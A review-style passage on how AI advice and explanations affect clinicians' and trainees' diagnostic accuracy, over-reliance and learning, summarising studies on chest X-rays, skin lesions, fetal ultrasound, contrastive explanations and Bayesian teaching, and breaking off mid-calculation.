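AI used only in training affects shared errors differently, because readers diagnose new patients without it. Each reader applies whatever rule they worked out from the examples. One may have learned to look for ragged edges and another to focus more on size, so they may misread different scans even though they trained with the same system. That would make AI in training safer for second opinions than AI in practice.

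But this advantage depends on the AI's errors having no pattern. If the AI called all small, smooth cancers harmless, everyone who trained with it could learn the same false rule. Three of these readers, working without AI, could then agree that a cancer was harmless and have no reason to suspect that their agreement had a common source. Shared errors are easier to deal with when readers use AI during diagnosis, because a hospital can switch it off for one of them.

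Students who had AI at both stages were the most accurate group in the lung cancer experiment, so a school would have good reason to choose that arrangement. But if they picked up the system's blind spots during training, they would have trouble noticing its errors in practice. We can't tell from their higher accuracy whether this happened.

Hospitals can keep judgements independent by having people decide before they see the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger (2026) compared the usual arrangement, where people see the AI's advice before deciding, with one that collects human and AI judgements separately. Collecting them separately gave more accurate results on all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation, and in almost all cases where the AI explained its answer. Berger attributes this to people being too poor at telling good advice from bad. Explanations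 evidently didn't improve that ability enough to make up for the lost independence.

The order of judgements also matters when the AI answers second. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors worked with a language model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's answer included every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48% of the time when it answered after the doctor, and 3% of the time when it answered first. When the model answers second, its agreement may therefore repeat the doctor's opinion rather than provide an independent one.

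### Measuring shared errors

People and software can fail on the same cases even though they work very differently. In mammography, lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose tend to be hard for AI as well. Software engineers once assumed that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. As Amoei and colleagues recount, Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 by running 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

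Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure the overlap before they adopt a language model. Clinicians first judge a set of cases without the model, the model judges the same cases, and the hospital counts how often both are wrong. In their worked example with 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong on 8.0%, the model alone on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%. The clinician's total error is therefore 9.5% and the model's 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on

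0.095 × 0.075 = 0.0071

or 0.71% of cases. The actual overlap is 2.1 times as large, so the model catches fewer of the clinician's mistakes than its accuracy suggests.

A medical school could use the same calculation to test whether training with AI leads its students to make the same mistakes. Two students who are each wrong on 20% of new scans should both be wrong on about 4% if their errors are independent. If pairs who trained with AI are both wrong on 12%, and equally accurate pairs who trained without it are both wrong on 6%, the students who used AI probably learned some of the same mistakes from it. The school could then check whether the scans that both students got wrong are the kind the AI gets wrong.

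Such a test needs many cases, because shared errors are rare when readers are good. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if the overlap is more than 1.2 times what would be expected if the errors were independent. At the error rates in that example, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals can set aside 20,000 cases with a confirmed diagnosis. Shared mistakes should be easier to detect among students, because they make more errors than experienced clinicians and a school can give the same scans to a whole class.

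## Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Readers who accept the same wrong advice make the same mistakes. An explanation could help them reject the advice, or it could give them a reason to accept it. The studies in this section measured people's decisions while they were using the system, not what they had learned once it was removed, so they are evidence about over-reliance. They are still relevant to learning because a trainee who accepts a wrong outline has no reason to work out what is wrong with it.

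### Chest X-rays with good and bad explanations

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to check an AI's reading of chest X-rays. They mainly sought people who were trained to read such images but weren't specialist radiologists, because this group usually has the most to gain from AI support.

Each participant judged 80 X-rays. Each X-ray came with a note about the patient and a single finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. They saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with a heat map and 20 with both. They believed that the advice in each set came from a different AI model, but the same classifier produced all of it. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 70% of the time.

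The heat maps were made with Grad-CAM, like those of the SickKids model, so they showed which areas most influenced the answer. They can look just like the confidence heat maps in the brain tumour experiment, but they don't show how uncertain the model is. The written explanations came from a model trained on real radiology reports, so they sounded like a radiologist's.

Three experienced radiologists judged whether each piece of advice was right. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. An explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still accompany the wrong diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a less accurate and a more accurate half, which gave four combinations of right or wrong advice with a more or less accurate explanation.

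| Advice | Explanation | Name | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Less accurate | Revealing | Collapsed lung tissue that wasn't there | Poor explanations helped readers notice the error |
| Right | Less accurate | Confusing | Inhaled food or fluid | Readers with text alone were 6.6 points more accurate than with a heat map and 5.7 more than with both |
| Wrong | More accurate | Misleading | Bleeding in the lung that wasn't there | Readers with text agreed with the wrong advice 10.1 points more often than with no explanation |
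| Right | More accurate | Convincing | Pneumonia | Readers were highly accurate, especially with text |

When the explanation matched the advice in quality (the revealing and convincing cases), readers were right about 77% of the time with no explanation or with text alone, 79% with a heat map and 84% with both. When the two didn't match, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. Text and heat map together lowered it by 3.9 points, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

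Over all 80 X-rays, the four displays made no significant difference, because the gains and losses cancelled out. On wrong advice, readers with text alone were 7.3 points less accurate than readers with text and a heat map. Since 30% of the advice was wrong, this cost them

0.3 × 7.3 = 2.2 points

of overall accuracy. An advantage of 3.1 points on the other 70% would be enough to make up for it. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy could therefore conclude that the choice of explanation didn't matter, even though one display made its doctors more likely to accept errors.

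Asking the doctors what they thought of the explanations wouldn't have helped either. They liked text alone best and heat maps alone least, even less than no explanation. On average, they thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate.

The experiment probably exaggerates how often people would encounter misleading explanations, because the researchers deliberately included explanations of every quality, and wrong advice usually came with less accurate ones. Several of the differences are also barely statistically significant. But their direction is plausible, and an accurate explanation can do harm for a simple reason.

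### How a true statement can support a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and the AI wrongly suggests bleeding in the lung because of a hazy shadow on the right side. The doctor finds the shadow on the X-ray, just as the explanation described, and feels more confident in the diagnosis. But the doctor has confirmed only that the shadow is there, not that bleeding caused it, since pneumonia also causes hazy shadows.

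How much a finding should change the doctor's mind depends on how common it is with each disease:

new odds of bleeding = old odds × (share of bleeding patients with the finding / share of pneumonia patients with it)

If the doctor initially thought pneumonia was four times as likely as bleeding, the odds of bleeding were 1 to 4. If 80% of patients with either disease have such a shadow, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4, so the shadow, though real, doesn't help the doctor choose between the two. Suppose instead that the patient had been coughing up blood, which happens to 60% of patients with bleeding and 6% of those with pneumonia (these figures are invented). The odds would rise to 10 to 4, making bleeding the more likely diagnosis.

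An explanation that lists only what fits the suggested answer doesn't show the doctor how that answer compares with others. Contrastive explanations are meant to show this by giving reasons for one answer over another.

Heat maps have the same problem. A map can highlight exactly the diseased part of the lung while the model names the wrong disease. In the trainee's case, a written explanation might be that the outlined area is much brighter than the surrounding brain, which is also true of swelling.

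Readers seem to catch errors partly by noticing that an explanation doesn't match the image, so developers could make a system's mistakes harder to spot by improving its descriptions without improving its diagnoses.

### Skin disease: lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison using photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 under a new title, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

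In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's answer and its confidence. Each of the others included a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

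The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy people gained or lost with the AI.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped the most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at judging it. The differences between the first three displays are small, but the language model's explanations did significantly more harm on the wrong cases than the answer and confidence alone.

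One could still argue for using them. Compared with confidence alone, the language model's explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for better and worse systems, the explanations would break even at an AI accuracy of *a*, where

4.8 × a = 6.5 × (1 − a)

This gives 58%, and most systems worth using are more accurate, so a company that cares only about average accuracy has good reason to add such explanations. But the calculation gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm, and it leaves out what people might learn from the errors they accept.

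The language model rarely invented features. More often it applied the standard warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, to moles that showed them only partly or unclearly. For one unusual but harmless mole, it wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person can see this but may not know that harmless moles can be asymmetric too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the model sound more confident, so a more cautious version might do less harm.

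#### Were the doctors resistant?

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They had to name the disease in each of 12 photographs, without a list of answers to choose from. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed with any of the displays.

Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors resist wrong advice. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that the lead author attributes this to clinicians forming their own diagnosis first and using their medical knowledge to test the AI's answer. Lay people may instead use the AI's explanation to form their opinion.

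The accuracy figures are weak evidence that doctors resisted the AI's wrong advice, although they may have. Doctors who are right 11.5% of the time can't become much less accurate, and replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis doesn't change their accuracy. To find out whether they resisted, we would need to know how often they adopted the AI's wrong answer.

The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. It counts participants as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Suppose a doctor ignores the AI completely and has an 11.5% chance of being right about each photograph. If the AI is wrong about two of them, the chance that the doctor gets both wrong is

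0.885 × 0.885 = 0.78

So this doctor would probably count as deferential without having deferred. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found more deferential people among them than among the physicians. This could mean that students trust AI more, but less skilled people would tend to look more deferential on this measure even if they didn't.

Other research suggests that explanations don't reliably protect clinicians. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The explanations failed to prevent the harm, but this result doesn't show that they made it worse.

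The physicians in the skin study gained the most accuracy from seeing only the AI's answer and confidence (25.8 points) and the least from the language model's explanations (17.7 points), though this difference could easily be chance. The physicians' own confidence rose significantly only with heat maps and written explanations, although neither made them more accurate than the simpler display. But with the written explanations, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. By Hunt's standard that is a benefit, because doctors who know when they are likely to be wrong can ask for help.

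Half the participants saw the AI's advice before answering. They then reconsidered the same image with the advice hidden, which is the closest this study came to an unaided test. Their final accuracy was about the same as that of people who had first judged the image alone. But they had seen the advice for the same image moments earlier, so the result can't show whether they learned anything they could use on a new patient.

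### The same explanation, different clinicians

Averages can also hide differences between people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied this at Oxford in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). Nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor estimated fetal age from ultrasound images by eye. None had trained for this, because clinicians normally take measurements instead.

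Each participant judged 65 images in each of three stages. They worked alone in the first, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw the estimate with an explanation in the third. The explanation matched parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data, in effect showing that the fetus resembled one known to be, say, 30 weeks old.

| Stage | Average error | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
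|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23.5 days | 3.18 |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days | 3.33 |
| With estimate and explanation | 14.3 days | 3.39 |

The model's estimate greatly reduced the error. Adding the explanation reduced it slightly more, but not significantly. Participants were a little more confident with the explanation, but their trust in the model and their reliance on it did not change significantly.

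Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance partly with the weight of advice:

weight = (estimate with AI − estimate alone) / (model's estimate − estimate alone)

The weight measures how far a person moves from their first guess toward the model's estimate, from 0 if they ignore the model to 1 if they adopt its estimate. If a sonographer first guesses 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and changes the guess to 213, the weight is 13/20, or 0.65. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them.

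Individual participants differed far more than these averages suggest. With explanations, one person's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time in both stages. Some estimated age less accurately with explanations. People who said the explanations had helped tended to improve (the correlation between their rating and the change in their error was −0.74). But nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, such as their age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

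Explanations may still affect reliance, since a study of ten people could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes it harder to detect changes within the same person. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The rise in confidence from explanations was only 0.06 points on a five-point scale, so it matters less than it first appears.

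This case also differs from the others because relying on the model more would have helped participants. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so they would have done better by copying it every time. Among participants shown explanations, failing to use the model's estimate when it was better was more than twice as common as relying on it when it was worse. A more persuasive explanation might have helped them, at least while they were using the system.

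An experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.61 after they saw the AI's prediction to 3.81 after they also saw an explanation, but their decisions became no more accurate. The increase in confidence didn't depend significantly on whether the prediction was right.

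### What happens on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They compared people working with AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores (with a small correction for sample size):

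g = (average of people with AI − average of the better one alone) / standard deviation

The result was −0.23. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the stronger of the two working alone. Neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

This is good evidence against assuming that explanations help, but it doesn't show that they do nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that used explanations with experiments that didn't, and the two groups also differed in their tasks, systems and participants. If explanations help when the AI is right and harm when it is wrong, as they did with the moles, we might also see an average near zero.

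*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers direct comparisons of AI with and without explanations, with 7,706 participants. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random person with explanations would beat a random person without them about 52.5% of the time. The benefit seems to be smaller in more rigorous studies. It was 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, in studies with a low risk.

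Haag excluded studies that gave explanations only after a task to help people with later tasks, so the estimate leaves out some of the research closest to the trainee's situation. The type of explanation didn't make a significant difference.

Explanations may help more when people find out the right answer. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results. Only ten included conditions in which participants received the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero.

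None of the experiments randomly varied the feedback, so some other difference between them could be responsible. But it makes sense that feedback would matter, because without it people can't discover which of the convincing explanations belonged to wrong answers.

### Radiologists who benefited from written reasoning

The best evidence on the other side comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of experience, to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one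 scan.

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the advice 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis (30.6%).

Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 patients when it reasoned step by step and about 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference. But the effect was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong.

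Still, this experiment shows that giving reasons for an answer doesn't always increase over-reliance. Its participants were experienced radiologists, while Kayser and colleagues tested students and non-specialists. An expert can check each step of an argument against what they know, and a longer argument gives them more places to find a mistake. A first-year trainee would find this harder.

The ranked list did worst, even though seeing alternatives might remind doctors that the first answer could be wrong. When the list's first diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop looking for others. Alternatively, the list's errors may have fallen on harder cases. Its first diagnosis was wrong for seven patients, compared with four for step-by-step reasoning,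 and some of the extra cases may have been misleading for the radiologists as well as the AI.

### Reasons to accept an answer and reasons to doubt it

Most of the explanations in these studies gave people reasons to accept the AI's answer, but the confidence heat map in the brain tumour experiment showed radiologists where the answer might be weak. This difference could be why radiologists with bad AI support did better when they saw the map, while lay people with wrong AI advice about moles did worse when they saw a written explanation.

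Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 scans. Without an explanation, a trainee accepts 64 of the 80 correct answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. An explanation that only makes the AI more persuasive might raise both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, to 72 correct answers and 12 wrong ones. A display that shows doubt when the AI is wrong might reduce the number of wrong answers the trainee accepts without changing the number of correct ones.

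| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Errors the trainee rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 10 |
| Reasons to accept | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 8 |
| Well-placed doubt | 64 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 14 |

With the persuasive explanation, the trainee accepts eight more right answers and only two more wrong ones, so it may well produce the best score that day. But the trainee rejects only eight errors, compared with 14 when the display shows doubt, and so has fewer chances to learn from the AI's mistakes.

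In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction directly, though with fact-checking instead of medicine. They gave 208 lay people eight claims and an AI's verdict on each. One group saw an explanation that justified the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, such as which pieces of evidence conflicted. A third saw no explanation. Everyone could see the AI's certainty as a percentage and open the evidence it had used.

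| Explanation | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Justified the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explained the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The averages fit the theory well, but none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. On average, justifications made people follow all advice a little more often, while explanations of uncertainty mainly reduced how often they followed wrong advice. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing.

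In the same experiment, however, 83% of people given no explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those given justifications and 55% of those given explanations of uncertainty. A trainee who receives either kind of explanation might similarly spend less time looking at the scan.

There is little medical evidence on showing clinicians an AI's uncertainty. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 pharmacists check whether photographs of pills matched the prescribed drug. Half saw how the AI's predictions varied when it analysed the image 50 times with random dropout. When the AI wrongly approved a drug, these pharmacists rejected the drug 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for those who weren't shown the AI's uncertainty.

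Lester and colleagues describe the display as a safeguard against such advice. But each group had 15 pharmacists, and the AI made this mistake only twice per person, so the percentages come from 30 decisions in each group, with 25 correct rejections against 23. Pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty also accepted drugs it had correctly approved less often than the others did (94.1% against 99.2%), and they were slightly less accurate over all the decisions (93.1% against 94.2%).

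Clinicians can also accept an answer because the system shows high confidence in it. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer cases. Low confidence scores made them more cautious, but high scores led them to trust the system too much and lowered their accuracy. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the system's confidence improved people's reliance on it overall, but they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. A map that shows too much confidence in a wrong outline can therefore make that outline more convincing, just as a written justification would.

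Showing an AI's uncertainty can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an AI that showed how uncertain it was. They still agreed with 12 of 30 wrong predictions. When the researchers added explanations of where the uncertainty came from, experts became more confident in the AI's prediction in four instances because the explanations matched their own doubts. An expert may reasonably trust a colleague who worries about the right things, but the colleague's answer can still be wrong.

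The data therefore suggest, but don't establish, that showing uncertainty is safer than giving reasons to accept an answer. The only direct test found no reliable difference, and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing confidence. None of these studies compared a written justification with an uncertainty map over the same image. To do that fairly, researchers would have to show both with the same wrong outlines and ensure that the map didn't give away the correct boundary. They would then have to ask participants to outline new scans without the system.

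## Explanations designed to teach the task

Developers usually add explanations to help people judge a single piece of advice, and any learning is a by-product. Some researchers instead design explanations to improve people's skill at the task, or to make them do more of the thinking. We know more about how these designs work when the system is right than when it is wrong.

Putting an explanation next to an answer may teach people very little. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked online participants which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat. Each nutrition fact, for example that avocados are high in fat, came up in three questions: one before any help, one with help and one afterwards without it. The learning score is the share of the possible improvement that people achieved, so going from 60% to 70% correct gives

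(70 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.25

| What people saw | Learning | Learning with only "correct" or "not quite" |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after giving their own answer | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without the AI's answer | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Only people who saw the explanation without an answer learned reliably more than those who got minimal feedback. Gajos and Mamykina think that people who could see the answer didn't need to work through the explanation, while the others had to figure out which meal it pointed to. Having people answer first didn't help them learn, although other studies have found that it reduces over-reliance.

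The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments don't show what happens when an explanation is false. People who use a false explanation to work out an answer might remember the explanation better than people who skip it. Withholding the answer is also difficult in tumour segmentation, because a confidence heat map shows the system's outline of the tumour as well as where its confidence is low.

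### Contrastive explanations

Contrastive explanations give reasons for choosing one answer over another, so a system has to choose which other answer to discuss. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts which answer a person is likely to have in mind and explains how its own answer differs.

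They tested it on a task that lay people could do, which was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One of these people, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The system works in four steps:

1. A task model chooses an exercise, here pilates.
2. A model of human choices predicts what people would choose instead, here resistance training. This alternative is called the foil.
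3. A contrast module compares the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences.
4. A language model, GPT-4, turns the differences into a short text.

The first two steps use the same scoring formula with different weights. An expert in human movement compared pairs of exercises for 12 fictional people, and the researchers found the weights that best reproduced the expert's 322 comparisons. They got the human weights the same way from 100 choices by 20 online workers. The human model was only moderately good. In 69% of cases, it correctly predicted which of two exercises a person would prefer.

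The contrast module uses the expert's weights. For each feature, it calculates

difference = weight × (match of the AI's choice − match of the foil)

With invented numbers, Natalie's case might look like this:

| Feature | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Indoors | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The text would say that resistance training builds more muscle but that pilates does more for flexibility, and it would leave out the indoor setting because that is the same for both exercises. An ordinary explanation, which Buçinca and colleagues call unilateral, would list everything in favour of pilates and never mention resistance training.

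#### What people learned

The analysis included 628 online participants. Each judged five cases alone, then 14 cases under one of five conditions, then five more alone. One group had no AI and another had unilateral explanations. Two groups saw contrastive explanations before answering, one with a predicted foil and the other with a randomly chosen foil. The last group answered first and then saw an explanation that compared the AI's choice with their own.

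| Condition | Correct when alone afterwards | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Unilateral | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, after own answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

(The scores are adjusted for how well people did before they had any help.)

People given contrastive explanations with a predicted foil scored 8 percentage points higher on the unaided test than people given unilateral explanations. The difference was statistically significant and equal to 0.4 of a question on the five-question test. With the AI's help, the contrastive group was right 56% of the time and the unilateral group 58%, compared with 31% for people without AI. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations improved skill without sacrificing accuracy. The difference in accuracy between the two groups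 was not significant, but the data are also compatible with a modest loss.

The predicted foil added 15 points compared with having no AI (47 − 32), a difference that *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the skilling effect. This figure is less secure than the 8-point advantage over unilateral explanations, because the researchers removed people from the AI groups if they scored below 20%, and the paper doesn't mention the same rule for the group without AI. If low scorers stayed in that group, the comparison favours the AI.

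It is also uncertain whether the benefit came from anticipating people's misconceptions. The predicted foil beat the random one by 6 points, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was usually a sensible alternative, so the experiment may have understated the benefit of a good prediction.

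The gain may not reflect much understanding either. The same seven exercises were available throughout, and the human model chose boxing and aerobics less often than the expert model did. Participants could have improved partly by noticing that the AI often recommended these two and choosing them more often themselves. The average scores can't distinguish this from learning to match an exercise to a person.

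#### The four wrong suggestions

The simulated AI was wrong on four of the 14 cases. Buçinca and colleagues didn't want these errors to be obvious, so they had the AI recommend the wrong exercise that the human model ranked highest. The foil was the wrong exercise ranked next. Participants therefore saw a comparison of two wrong answers, and the right one was among the five exercises left out of the comparison.

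These errors were probably easy to accept because many people would have made them anyway. This also makes the acceptance rates hard to interpret, since someone who had already chosen the wrong exercise counts as over-reliant if the AI suggests the same one. Accuracy is better evidence of harm. On these four cases, people with AI were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

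Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance, even for people who had answered first. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that explaining why a person's own answer is worse may be especially persuasive. Participants who rejected the AI's choice also picked the foil (the alternative it was compared with) more often when the display named it, and the predicted foil was always wrong.

This kind of error could mislead the trainee in the tumour example, where the system included swelling in its outline, as novices tend to do. A contrastive display built in the same way might compare the system's wide outline with an even wider one that "many people" would draw. The trainee would correctly learn that the wider outline is worse, but might also conclude that the system's outline is right.

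We don't know whether participants picked up errors like this, because the paper doesn't report unaided scores for cases that resembled the four wrong ones. The explanations contained only true facts about exercise, even when the suggestion was wrong, so participants could learn something useful from a bad recommendation. A medical system might get the facts wrong too. Buçinca and colleagues recommend showing such explanations only when the model is confident, but segmentation models often make confident errors, which this rule wouldn't screen out.

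The unaided test came immediately after the practice, and the participants weren't clinicians. Doctors might learn less because they already know most of the facts, or more because they can connect a contrast to what they know. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians wanted a system to explain why its choice differed from established guidelines. In medicine, an explanation could contrast the system's choice with the guideline, without having to guess what a particular doctor is thinking.

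#### Other tests of contrast

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) gave 85 students and recent graduates either a standard chatbot or one of three versions designed to make them think. On a logic problem, users of the contrastive version, which presented counterarguments and quizzes, scored 0.74 standard deviations higher than users of the standard chatbot, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A version that gave guided hints produced a reliable gain of 1.14 standard deviations. With only about 21 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit from contrast. Users of the contrastive version also skipped about two-thirds of its quizzes.

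*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of software that chooses actions based on its stored beliefs and goals. Contrastive explanations were shorter than full ones and increased people's trust and their confidence that the software was behaving correctly. That increase is a drawback when the software is behaving incorrectly.

### Bayesian teaching

Bayesian teaching treats an explanation as a lesson made of examples. A program simulates a learner, tries different sets of examples on it, and selects one that leads the learner to the intended belief. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, applied this method to AlbuNet, a neural network for detecting pneumothorax on chest X-rays. Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung.

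The system tries to teach radiologists what the AI will say about an X-ray, whether or not the AI is correct. If the AI misses a pneumothorax, the system looks for examples that lead a simulated learner to answer "no pneumothorax" too. Learning to predict the AI could help radiologists catch its mistakes, but it is different from learning to diagnose.

Each set has four X-rays from the training data: one on which the AI correctly found a pneumothorax, one it correctly cleared, one false alarm and one miss. If all sets are equally acceptable to begin with, the rule is

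chance of choosing a set = learner's probability of the AI's answer after seeing that set / sum of these probabilities for all sets

If three possible sets lead the learner to assign the AI's answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the first set has a 0.9/1.5 = 60% chance of being chosen. In practice, the program sampled 10,000 sets and picked one that made the learner almost certain of the AI's answer.

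The simulated learner isn't much like a radiologist. It starts with AlbuNet's estimate of how likely each pixel is to show pneumothorax. It uses the four examples only to set two cut-offs, roughly how high the estimates must be and how many pixels must reach that level. A radiologist looking at the same four X-rays sees ribs, lung edges and skin folds, and may learn something quite different.

#### The test with radiologists

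The participants were seven radiology residents and one medical student. In the first part, they diagnosed an X-ray themselves and then saw the four examples, each with the correct diagnosis, the AI's answer and a map of the AI's pixel estimates. They then saw the map for the original X-ray and predicted the AI's answer. On average, they predicted correctly for six of eight X-rays, better than if they had assumed that the AI agreed with them.

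This is weak evidence that the examples helped. The AI's answer is calculated from the same pixel estimates that the map displays, so a large bright patch on the map nearly reveals the answer. Nobody made predictions without the examples and maps, so we can't tell how much either contributed.

In the second part, participants saw the AI's answer and decided whether to certify the AI for similar images. The AI was right on half of the X-rays.

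| AI's answer | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 18 |
| Wrong | 25 | 39 |

Participants were somewhat able to tell good answers from bad, but they still certified 39% of the wrong ones. In 16 of those 25 cases, they said one reason was that they agreed with the AI's answer, so they had apparently made the same mistake or accepted it. Half of the X-rays in this part came with only the map, and adding the four examples made no reliable difference.

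*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test that used everyday photographs and included a group without explanations. People in that group tended to assume that the AI would identify the photographs as they did. They correctly predicted 85.3% of its right answers but only 32.5% of its mistakes. People given examples and maps predicted more of its mistakes (44.0%) but fewer of its right answers (78.9%).

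The explanations made people more suspicious, which helped with mistakes and hurt with correct answers. Two-thirds of the AI's answers in this experiment were wrong, so people with explanations predicted the AI better overall. If the gain and loss stayed the same for other systems, the explanations would break even at an error rate *e* where

11.4 × e = 6.4 × (1 − e)

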